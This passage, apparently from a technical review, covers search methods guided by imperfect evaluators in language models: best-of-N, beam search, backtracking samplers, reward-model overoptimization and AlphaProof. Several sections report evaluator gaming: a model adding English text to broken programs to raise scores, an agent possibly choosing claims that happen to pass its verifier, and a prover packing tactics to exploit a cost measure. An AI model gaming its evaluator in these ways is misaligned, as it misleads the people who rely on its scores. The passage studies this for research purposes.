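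During iterative correction on the mathematics problems, the base model exploited one such pattern by adding explanations in ordinary English to its programs. The programs no longer ran, but the explanations repeated words from the problem, which raised CodeLlama's scores. Accuracy fell to 10.2 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for best-of-N. When the evaluator also ran the programs, the accuracy of iterative correction rose to 42.2 per cent.

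Overrated revisions caused similar harm on Spider. Of 37 questions that best-of-N answered correctly and iterative correction did not, iterative correction had found a correct query for 15 and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

### Stronger evaluators

These evaluators are weak by current standards. Even in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo ranked 93.8 per cent of the mathematics pairs correctly, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full searches because of its cost. Later experiments with stronger evaluators mostly swap one evaluator for another instead of setting an error rate directly.

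*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares evaluators trained in different ways, using the same base model and a beam of four prefixes throughout. With 12 candidates per prefix, the best evaluator beat one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9 per cent on each of two sets of mathematics problems. Its lead was larger with more candidates per prefix, as one would expect if search exploits the evaluator's errors. Dalal and colleagues also found that beam search improved results when guided by a trained evaluator, but not when guided by the base model's own probabilities.

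However, a trained evaluator is not always accurate enough to improve search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), tree search guided by a trained process evaluator used more compute than best-of-N and did not outperform it. The evaluator estimated the chance of success poorly, and its scores became less reliable further into a solution. The tree search method with the best average rank used the evaluator only on finished solutions.

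Another way to strengthen an evaluator is to give it more computation. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tests this on agents that answer questions by searching the web. With GLM-4.5, searching more raised accuracy from 35.7 to 40.8 per cent, using about 560 additional tool calls. Adding an evaluator raised accuracy faster, and giving the evaluator more computation raised it further, by an amount that depended on the model and the method.

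The model that proposes steps can matter more than the evaluator that judges them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the two separately and found that the proposing model had the larger effect. But models of different sizes judged steps about equally well in that study, so changing the evaluator hardly changed its accuracy.

### What an evaluator can save in principle

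Botta and colleagues combine experiments on backtracking with a theorem about searching without a process evaluator. In their example, the base model writes T − 1 fair coin flips as zeros and ones, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret string of flips, when it makes the number even. The task is to find an output with an even number of ones that the base model could have written.

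Trying a wrong string rules out only that string. For T = 20 there are 524,288 candidates, and finding the right one by trying them in random order takes about half that many queries on average. Botta and colleagues give the full number of candidates as the lower bound, which is too high by a factor of about 2, but the number of queries still grows exponentially with T.

An evaluator that correctly identifies which prefixes can still succeed reduces the search to at most two checks per digit, or 40 in total, but it would need access to the secret string. An evaluator that checks only whether the number of ones can still be even accepts every prefix of 19 digits, because one of the two possible final digits always makes the number even.

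In a second example, the base model flips coins, and a correct output has to select numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. An evaluator that recognised every prefix that cannot lead to a correct output would have to solve this problem. The theorem therefore counts only calls to the base model, not the evaluator's computation.

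### Backtracking out of mistakes

For their main experiment, Botta and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. The training strings had mostly round brackets, and the test prompts had mostly square ones. Botta and colleagues collected prefixes at which the model had gone wrong, and from these it produced a valid string only 33.1 per cent of the time.

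They first forced the model to erase some tokens before continuing, without using an evaluator. Accuracy rose to 36.6 per cent after erasing one token, 43.8 after two, 59.1 after four and 79.0 after eight. Erasing a single token helps little because most of the unusual prefix that caused the mistake is still there.

They then trained an evaluator to decide when to backtrack. This single layer of 1,024 weights took the language model's internal state as input and classified 93 per cent of held-out strings correctly. With one backtrack allowed, accuracy was 42.1 per cent when the backtrack was two tokens long and 50.0 per cent when it was four, somewhat below the results of forced backtracking. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, accuracy reached 92.1 per cent.

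On 10,000 new prompts, allowing four backtracks of four tokens reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200. When the sampler already excluded improbable tokens, errors fell less, from 240 to 179. Botta and colleagues examined 225 remaining errors and found that the program had used all its backtracks in every case, so even a perfect evaluator could not have prevented them at that point.

A test with real code compares evaluators more directly. CodeLlama, this time with 7 billion parameters, wrote test cases for a simple Python function. In every row of the table except the first, the search could backtrack up to four times, by four tokens each time. The last column is the share of 800 requested test cases that were correct and distinct, with standard errors.

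| Evaluator | Accuracy on prefixes | Correct and distinct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% ± 4.2 |
| Random scores | 50% | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
| Trained, one layer | 96% | 71.4% ± 1.1 |
| Trained, eight layers | 97% | 68.4% ± 1.5 |
| Exact rules | 100% | 71.9% ± 2.2 |

The best trained evaluator did about as well as exact rules, and using it required generating only 3 per cent more tokens than sampling without an evaluator. Botta and colleagues suggest that the base model had become the limiting factor. Backtracking ten tokens at a time reduced the result to 62.2 per cent, perhaps because each rewritten token is another chance to make a mistake. Each of these differences is less than twice its standard error, so five runs per setting do not firmly establish any of them.

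### The experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues ran five experiments with VGB, their random walk that can erase steps. They mainly compared it with step-by-step guided sampling, which uses the same evaluator but only moves forward.

The experiment on the three-letter task, where valid outputs contain no c, varied the evaluator's accuracy by training it on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 sampled outputs. T ranged from 5 to 10. Both methods used exact final scores, so every output was valid, and the methods were compared on how closely their output frequencies matched the target. VGB matched the target more closely, and its advantage grew with T. VGB's step count grew roughly as T² when the evaluator had plenty of training data, but apparently faster when it had little. This is the pattern the theorem predicts, since evaluator errors increase the running time.

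In the parity task, information about whether a block is correct arrives one step late. The base model writes blocks of four or five digits, and the last digit of each block shows whether the number of ones before it was odd. An output is correct if every block ends in 0. A neural network easily learns what the last digit means but takes much longer to learn to predict it from the earlier digits. Until it does, a sampler that only moves forward gets each block right half the time, so it gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. When the next digit would make the block incorrect, VGB erases earlier digits until it can continue differently.

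For outputs of 32 to 50 digits, VGB found correct ones faster than forward sampling did, except with the least trained evaluators, and its lead grew with T. The theorem does not cover this case because the evaluator gives positive scores to dead ends. Some of the lead may also come from making the forward sampler start over whenever it gets stuck.

The bracket experiment had no exact final check. Rohatgi and colleagues used each method to draw 3,000 completions of one difficult prefix. The last column of the table is the average number of steps divided by the share of correct outputs.

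| Method | Correct | Distinct correct outputs | Steps per output | Steps per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 | 607 |
| Step-by-step guided sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 | 29 |
| Best of 8 candidates for every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 | 139 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 | 422 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 | 81 |

VGB combined high accuracy with variety, but it took 23 times as many steps as forward sampling. Adding momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps. If an exact check were available and any correct output would do, repeated forward sampling would use by far the least computation.

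Another experiment compared output frequencies on 12 prefixes, this time with exact final scores. The average error in the positions of opening brackets was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for forward sampling. VGB with momentum did no better than forward sampling on this measure. Rejection sampling, which gets the frequencies exactly right, took 604 steps on average against 416 for VGB, so backtracking saves little on problems this short.

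Results for Python test cases were mixed. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, generated 32-token outputs. VGB reproduced the distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. It was about equal on variety and slightly worse on the types of object in the lists (0.0172 against 0.0157), though the latter difference was within the standard error. In a further test, backtracking no longer helped when the evaluator used the model's internal state for only the latest token instead of an average over all tokens.

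The last task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e, which the base model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The evaluator gave a prefix with k tokens left a value of α^k if it contained no e, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of forward sampling for a broad range of α. At α = 0.5, the evaluator underestimates the base model's chance of success from the empty prefix by a factor of about 2.6 million. This error shrinks steadily as the text gets longer, so it mostly pushes the walk forward and leaves the ranking of equally long prefixes unchanged.

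### Stopping at the first complete output

In these experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete output. The theorem does not cover this version, but the resulting bias may be small. One example is the three-letter task with T = 100 and an evaluator that overrates prefixes ending in a by 10 per cent. Treating the walk as an electrical network gives an average of about 50.1 a's in its first complete output, compared with a target of 50 and 52.4 for forward sampling.

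*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) tests a version of VGB that generates points in continuous space, and varies only the size of the evaluator's error. With a large error, the distance between the generated points and the target fell from 2.78 after 512 complete samples to 1.07 after 32,768, compared with 1.00 for an exact evaluator. Particle methods continued to produce points in the wrong proportions under strong errors. This is good evidence that evaluator error can slow a backtracking sampler without changing the distribution it eventually reaches, although the experiment did not involve text.

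### Independent errors and short outputs

The database experiment simulated independent errors, which make a search that takes the maximum score look worse than shared errors would, and a search that averages scores look better. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10 per cent of outputs, and a search scores five wrong completions of the same prefix. If the errors are independent, the highest score wrongly marks the prefix as good 41 per cent of the time, but a majority vote does so only 0.9 per cent of the time. If the errors are shared, so that the evaluator misjudges either all five completions or none, both methods are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

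In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) also assume independent errors in their main proof, but note that real errors may be correlated across prefixes with similar meanings. Their search method keeps prefixes that score well and differ from one another. With the same evaluator, it improved on ordinary guided search by 17 to 35 per cent on average. A tendency for similar prefixes to share errors could explain the improvement, though variety can also help for other reasons.

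The experiments also provide little evidence about how the number of steps grows with T, because the step counts for the three-letter task cover only T = 5 to T = 10. Over that range, T² grows by a factor of 4, and so does an exponential that rises by 32 per cent each time T increases by 1. The two curves differ by at most about 13 per cent within the range, but at T = 100 the exponential would be about 700 million times larger.

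## Experiments that raise search effort against a fixed evaluator

A larger search finds more good outputs, but also more outputs that the evaluator overrates. To see which effect is larger, researchers keep the evaluator fixed, increase the number of candidates, and judge the results by a more reliable measure.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed true scores for far more outputs than people could judge, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels for pairs of outputs. They then used best-of-N sampling to pick the outputs that a small evaluator scored highest, and treated the large model's scores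 for those outputs as the true scores.

As N grew, the small evaluator's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true score with the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen outputs from the base model's. For best-of-N, d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N). The constant α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast overrated outputs erode it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger evaluators reached higher peaks.

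Past the peak, the gain declines slowly because d grows very slowly with N. If the peak is at N = 100, then by the formula the best of 1,000 outputs keeps 92 per cent of the peak gain, the best of 10,000 keeps 74 per cent, and the gain reaches zero only at about 5 million. An experiment that stops at 16 outputs could easily miss the decline.

The stand-in also limits what the experiment can establish. The small evaluators learned from a neural network that scores outputs consistently, and the "true score" that falls is the score this network assigns. People disagree with one another, and their judgements may differ from a trained evaluator's in other ways.

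### A formula for the largest useful pool

Dalal and colleagues treat the experiment by Gao and colleagues as a beam search of depth one and ask how wide a beam can usefully be. In their model, where only one of n candidates is right, the bias of the maximum raises the top wrong score by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ, the right candidate's lead in true quality, and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

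n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The largest useful pool depends heavily on the evaluator's quality. It is 2.6 candidates if the lead Δ equals σ, 8 if the lead is 2σ, 91 if it is 3σ, and about 3,000 if it is 4σ. In the experiments, each of the k prefixes in the beam has k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates. A beam of width 2 therefore requires a lead of about 1.5σ, and a beam of width 4 requires 2.3σ.

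Selection still beats a random pick beyond this limit. With 16 candidates and a lead of 2.33σ, the point at which search stops helping according to the formula, the right candidate scores highest about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random pick. With a lead of only σ, far below the supposed requirement, it still scores highest 26 per cent of the time.

The formula is also too strict for small pools, where the approximation overstates the bias. Dalal and colleagues call their criterion a necessary condition for search to help, but they note that the real limit may be higher, because there may be several correct candidates and a beam keeps more than one candidate. The formula therefore gives a cautious lower bound on the real limit, and a search that exceeds it can still be worthwhile.

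### Two evaluators at beam widths one to four

The experiment used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark covering ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated solutions of up to 24 steps. One evaluator was the base model's own perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Lower perplexity counted as better. The other evaluator was Math-Shepherd, a trained process evaluator with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

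| Base model | Evaluator | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math-Shepherd | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Math-Shepherd | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

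With perplexity as the evaluator, a beam of width 4 lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the trained evaluator, the three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The standard errors are large, up to 3.4 points for perplexity at width 4. Assuming the results at different widths are independent, the two losses are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors and the gains are about 2. A question-by-question comparison might be more precise. The contrast between the evaluators is more convincing than any single loss because it appears in all three models.

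These results do not confirm the formula. Dalal and colleagues never measured Δ or σ, so they inferred the maximum useful width from the results instead of predicting it. Widths above 4 were impractical to test because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single graphics processor. With the trained evaluator, accuracy was highest at the largest width tested, so the experiment did not find a width beyond which accuracy falls.

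In the model, selection never does worse than chance, so the model cannot explain the losses with perplexity, if they are real. To cause them, perplexity would have to favour wrong steps outright or give them more widely spread scores, which is plausible for a measure of fluency. In 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4, the wrong solution always had the better perplexity. But a wider search usually finds better scores whether or not its answers are right, so these cases alone are weak evidence about the cause.

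Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems before running a wider beam. They also propose subtracting the estimated bias from the top score, but they have not tested this. The subtraction would not change which candidate scores highest within one pool, but it could help when a search compares the best scores of pools of different sizes.

### Where repeated sampling overtakes beam search

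Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, extended the comparison to wider beams. They had beam search and independent sampling each produce the same number of finished solutions, from 1 to 32, and counted the problems for which each method found at least one correct solution. This measure assumes an exact final check, because it counts a problem as solved even if nothing identifies the correct solution.

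Beam search did better with few finished solutions and worse with more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, beam search with a step-by-step evaluator was more than 20 points ahead at one finished solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, beam search with an evaluator that estimates the chance of a correct answer fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

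The next table shows the lead of beam search over independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath-7B on MATH problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. The last column shows the results when the training set had no level 5 problems.

| Evaluator estimates | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, new to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
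| Chance of success | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Correctness of steps | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Correctness of steps | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the base model complete the prefixes at each step, 4 times each on GSM8K and 16 times each on MATH. They called a prefix valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches guided by estimates of success, the base model had written valid prefixes, but the evaluator ranked them too low to be kept. With up to 256 candidates at the first step, more problems had a valid prefix available, but the evaluator picked one only slightly more often, or even less often.

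A small calculation shows why permanent pruning produces this pattern. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a beam search has a 97 per cent chance of keeping at least one good prefix at each of ten steps. The search then succeeds at most 74 per cent of the time. This is far better than a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of 13 independent attempts succeeds is slightly higher, and with 32 attempts it reaches 97 per cent. Independent sampling has no such ceiling because no evaluator can remove an attempt. A wider beam raises the ceiling only if the evaluator makes different mistakes about different prefixes.

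For every solution it finished, beam search sampled eight candidates per step, so it generated up to eight times as much text as independent sampling. If both methods had generated the same amount of text, independent sampling would probably have caught up earlier.

### When the evaluator also has to choose

When users have no exact way to check answers, a correct solution helps them only if the evaluator picks it. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* measures the accuracy of the chosen answer on 23 mathematical benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its companion process evaluator throughout.

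| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one correct among 8 solutions | 79.8% |
| Best of 8, by score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam of 4 prefixes, 6 continuations each | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 continuations at every step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 20 continuations at every step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

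Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly selects a promising or rarely tried prefix, completes it, and averages the final score into the scores of all the prefixes that led to it. This method and the beam search did slightly worse than best-of-8, but the differences are not statistically significant.

Accuracy stayed about the same when the number of continuations per step rose from 6 to 20, and also when an adaptive rule kept sampling until a higher step score seemed unlikely to justify the extra computation. The base model wrote at least one correct solution for 79.8 per cent of the problems, about 7 points more than the share answered correctly when the evaluator was used to choose. Choosing with the evaluator was only 1.3 points more accurate than a majority vote, which needs no evaluator.

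The correlation between the evaluator's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were therefore less informative early in a solution, although the paper describes reliability as declining with reasoning depth. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because even the exact V* correlates less with the outcome at an early prefix, when later random steps can still affect whether the solution succeeds. These correlations don't establish how much of the difference comes from evaluator error.

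These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. Independent sampling finds more correct solutions when N is large, but it loses some of that advantage when the evaluator, rather than an exact check, chooses the final answer.

### A tree with a limit on every level

If permanent pruning loses solutions and unrestricted tree search costs too much, an algorithm might combine backtracking with a cap on the number of prefixes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, propose such a method. It works as follows:

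1. Allow at most W unfinished prefixes of each length.
2. Find the deepest level that is full. Only prefixes at that level or deeper can be extended.
3. Among these, choose the prefix with the highest sum of average score and a bonus for having been tried rarely.
4. Sample one step, score the new prefix, and average the score into those of all its ancestors.
5. Repeat until N solutions are complete, and return the one with the highest score.

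The search can return to an earlier prefix, but not to one above the deepest full level. It creates at most W·T + N prefixes, which is 144 when W = 8, T = 16 and N = 16.

Two optional rules change this basic version. After completing a solution, the search can delete all unfinished prefixes that share its first step, which makes room for different approaches. It can also stop once two solutions give the same answer and return the one with the higher score.

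Xu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The same model judged the steps, reasoning at length before each verdict. The table gives average accuracy and tokens generated per problem, in thousands, first with a target of 16 finished solutions and then with smaller settings that bring the other methods closer in token use.

| Method | Accuracy, 16 solutions | Tokens | Accuracy, smaller settings | Tokens |
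|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 38.8% | 36.4 | 39.4% | 22.1 |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47.9 | 41.3% | 20.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 41.2% | 115.4 | 38.7% | 32.9 |
| Width-limited search, basic | 41.7% | 20.9 | – | – |
| Width-limited search, both rules | 45.7% | 29.7 | – | – |

Most of the gain seems to come from the deletion rule, although Xu and colleagues credit the width limit. With nearly the same number of tokens, the basic version beats a well-chosen beam search by 0.4 points. Adding the deletion rule raises accuracy from 41.7 to 44.9 per cent, and then adding the stopping rule raises it to 45.7. Deletion forces the search to try different first steps, which should help if the evaluator makes the same errors on similar prefixes. Joo and Klabjan's results with varied prefixes are consistent with this explanation.

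More search effort brought diminishing returns for the other methods. As beam search went from about 4,000 to 48,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent and then fell to 40.7. Best-of-N improved from 36.0 per cent with 2 solutions to 38.8 with 16. Beam search's 0.6-point drop is too small to count as the decline that Gao and colleagues found, and 16 solutions are probably too few to test for that decline in best-of-N.

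The token counts leave out the evaluator's text. Best-of-N needs one verdict per finished solution, while the other methods need one at every step, and a verdict with extended reasoning can be longer than the step it evaluates, so their compute savings over best-of-N are unclear. Time per problem can also increase much more than the token count. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the width-limited search generated 1.4 times as many tokens as best-of-N but took 7 times as long, because each step has to wait for earlier scores.

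With that base model, Xu and colleagues also replaced a trained evaluator with Llama's own judgements. Accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points for every search method. The choice of evaluator therefore mattered more than the choice of method, since the best and worst methods differed by 8 points under the trained evaluator and 5 under Llama's judgements.

Whether tree search beats majority voting also depends on the task. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo tree search with majority voting at equal computation, using Qwen3-14B as both base model and judge. Voting scored higher on competition mathematics, 46.7 to 43.3 per cent, but tree search scored higher on programming, 34.0 to 29.4 per cent. A plausible reason is that correct mathematical answers match exactly, so they can be counted as votes for the same answer,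 while correct programs rarely look alike.

### Completing a prefix before judging it

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that a search can get better results from the same evaluator by changing what the evaluator scores. It starts with a particle method that extends 16 partial outputs in blocks. On programming tasks, the evaluator runs unit tests and checks the syntax. An unfinished function usually fails its tests even if it is promising, so scores for prefixes provide little information.

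Their improved version looks ahead when the program has copied a low-scoring prefix. It proposes a different last block, samples two continuations of both the old and the new version, and scores the continuations. It then randomly keeps or replaces the block, with odds that depend on the scores and the base model's probabilities. If it sampled unlimited continuations and ran each to the end, the lookahead term would be the exact expected value of the future scores, which plays the same role as V*.

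The table compares the two versions with the same evaluators. HumanEval is a set of Python programming tasks.

| Base model | MATH500, prefix only | With lookahead | HumanEval, prefix only | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6% | 78.2% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 78.1% |

Lookahead uses more computation, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also varied the number of particles from 2 to 128 on 82 of the programming tasks. The prefix-only version stopped improving after 16 particles, at 73 per cent. The version with lookahead kept improving and reached 94 per cent at about 144,000 tokens per problem. More computation alone therefore does not explain the difference.

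Best-of-N also levelled off at 73 per cent in this experiment, but it ranked programs by the base model's probabilities and never used the unit tests, so the result does not show how best-of-N would perform with the same evaluator as the search. If the tests that guide the search also grade it, the search has an exact final check. Best-of-N with that check would solve every task for which it drew at least one correct program.

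### Number puzzles and crosswords

Azarmehr and colleagues tested backtracking on two puzzles, using GPT-4 both to propose steps and to judge them. They proved that a search with exact distances to a solution needs to keep only one prefix. Because GPT-4's estimates are not exact, the version they tested keeps every prefix it has found and picks the next one to extend at random, strongly favouring those that seem close to a solution.

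In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. On 100 hard games, the method solved 81 per cent using 15,300 tokens on average. Tree of Thoughts, a beam search that keeps five prefixes, solved 74 per cent using 19,200 tokens on average. The 7-point difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Part of the token saving comes from stopping as soon as a solution appears, while the beam search has to process every level in full.

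The new method also ran two short searches per game and counted a success if either found a solution. This is fair because simple arithmetic can check an answer exactly. If the runs were independent and all games equally hard, a single run would solve about 56 per cent, so the second run may account for much of the method's success.

The method solved 3 of the 20 crossword puzzles in the test and got 50.0 per cent of words right, using 66,800 tokens per puzzle. Tree of Thoughts, limited to 20 search steps, solved 1 and got 39.5 per cent of words right, using 73,400 tokens. The Tree of Thoughts figures come from another paper, and 20 puzzles are too few to establish which algorithm is better.

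### A loophole that the search did not find

None of these experiments gave the search an obvious way to raise its score without improving its output. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built an experiment that did. A language model designed machine-learning systems and gave reasons for its choices, such as the claim that a certain feature of the data was important. The evaluator tested each claim by reversing the choice, for instance by removing the feature and retraining, and measured how much accuracy fell. The score was the average fall in accuracy over all claims.

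Because the score is an average over claims, the model can raise it by leaving out claims that have no effect. If one claim out of eight has a large effect and the others have none, stating only that claim multiplies the score by eight without changing the system. Lee and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make fewer claims as the search gave the score more weight.

Lee and colleagues first found that their earlier version of the search had hardly tested this, because the evaluator's average contribution to the search objective was less than 9 per cent of the normal variation in accuracy. They then raised the evaluator's weight, which increased its contribution to as much as 64 times that variation. In 72 per cent of runs at the highest weight, the evaluator changed which system the search reported, sometimes lowering validation accuracy by up to 19 points. Yet the number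 of claims showed no significant downward trend on any of the six data sets, even when they changed the search rule and allowed up to 38 proposals per run.

The model was able to make fewer claims, since the number fell by 18 to 35 per cent on four data sets when a prompt explained the scoring rule and asked for a shorter list. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of exploitation largely to the design of the search. The feedback never mentioned the number of claims, and the runs were too short for the model to discover by trial and error how that number affected the score. The evaluator also tested some claims in groups, so dropping a claim did not always raise the score. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the evaluator would withstand a longer search.

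When the model could query the evaluator up to four times before submitting a proposal, it made fewer claims on four of the six data sets and a larger share of them passed, though most of these changes were within the variation between identical runs. On a credit-scoring data set, the share that passed rose from 40 to 50 per cent, while the average effect of the claims on new data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Some of that fall may come from rules in the evaluator that limit the scores of small systems. If the rest is real, the model was selecting claims that happened to pass the test, and anyone who measured only the pass rate would have mistaken this for progress.

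## Search systems in use: proof checkers, test suites and learned judges

Working search systems check finished outputs with a proof checker, with programs that score or test other programs, or with a neural network that judges them. Evaluator errors should mostly waste computation in systems with a proof checker and produce wrong answers in systems with a learned judge. Published results rarely test this directly, because developers usually report how many problems a system solved, not how much the evaluator helped or how much computation the failed searches used.

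### How AlphaProof finds formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a finished proof. Users build proofs out of tactics, which are commands that either finish the current goal or replace it with new ones.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's search system for Lean, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The evaluator therefore estimates a distance in steps, as in classical heuristic search, not a chance of success. If a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, the distance is that of the longest part, so parts that need 3, 5 and 12 tactics count as 12. The search works as follows:

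1. Starting from the theorem, repeatedly follow the tactic with the best total of two terms. One is γ^(k−1), where k is the estimated number of tactics to the end of the proof and γ is slightly below 1. The other is a bonus for tactics that the network considers probable but the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching an unexplored state, sample new tactics and run them in Lean. Discard those that Lean rejects, and merge those that lead to the same state.
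3. Estimate the remaining distance from the new state and update the estimates along the path.
4. Repeat until Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, or the budget runs out.

The search also samples further tactics at states it visits often, so it can return to an early state and try a new tactic. Merging states is hard for ordinary text but easy here because Lean displays the exact goals that remain. Cycles are also easy to detect. Kripner and Straka (2026) found in *NanoProof* that 18 per cent of otherwise valid tactics in one run led back to a goal already on the path.

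Lean rejects an invalid tactic at once, but a valid tactic can still lead to a false goal. AlphaProof's evaluator gets little training in recognising such dead ends because it trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, so it probably overrates many dead ends. This wastes time but cannot produce an invalid proof.

Some problems that AlphaProof attempted from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model guessed 500 candidate answers for each. In searches of up to ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99 per cent of the wrong answers to one problem, 98 per cent to another and only 7 per cent to a third. The remaining wrong answers could only add to the computation. AlphaProof proved the right answers to all three problems after two to three days of computation on each.

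The next table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solves as it uses more computation, measured in time on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs). In the last two rows, AlphaProof also retrains its network on variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

| Computation per problem | 258 past IMO problems | 189 Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
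| 50 days, with retraining | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with retraining | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 percentage points. Retraining added more but took much more compute. It improved the proposed tactics and the distance estimates at the same time, so these results don't show how much the evaluator contributed.

### Turning the evaluator off

In *Reap*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison with a similar prover of 1.7 billion parameters. They set the estimated distance to zero at every state and left the rest of the search unchanged. The prover then solved 193 of the 244 competition-style problems in miniF2F, compared with 195 when the evaluator was on. The evaluator made proofs about 6 per cent shorter on the 193 problems that both versions solved.

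This does not show that accuracy is unimportant, because the test counted the problems solved within a very large budget of 32 attempts, each with up to 8,192 search iterations. The full system solved 188 problems with only 512 iterations per attempt, so the larger budget could add little. A test at small budgets, or a comparison of the time to each proof, would be more informative. The version without the evaluator also kept a network trained on proofs found with the evaluator's help.

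The prover uses a separate program to pick relevant theorems from Lean's library, and this program made a larger difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one, the number of solved problems fell from 195 to 185. With another simple replacement, it fell to 165.

Training also led to a mild form of exploitation. It rewarded proofs with fewer tactics, and its last stage kept only the successful proofs with the lowest estimated cost for each theorem, so the network learned to pack several operations into one tactic. Between the last two stages, the average proof fell from 11.2 tactics to 5.2, while the median time to run a tactic rose from 15 to 43 milliseconds. Multiplying these figures suggests that whole proofs took about a third longer to run. The proofs were still valid, so this flaw in the cost measure only wasted computation. Wang and colleagues suggest including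 running time or text length in the measure.

### Tree search against plain loops

A language model can also write a whole proof and revise it using Lean's error messages, without any tree search. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way and compared it with more structured systems that use the same language model. After each failed submission, the model summarises what it has learned and continues from its current file.

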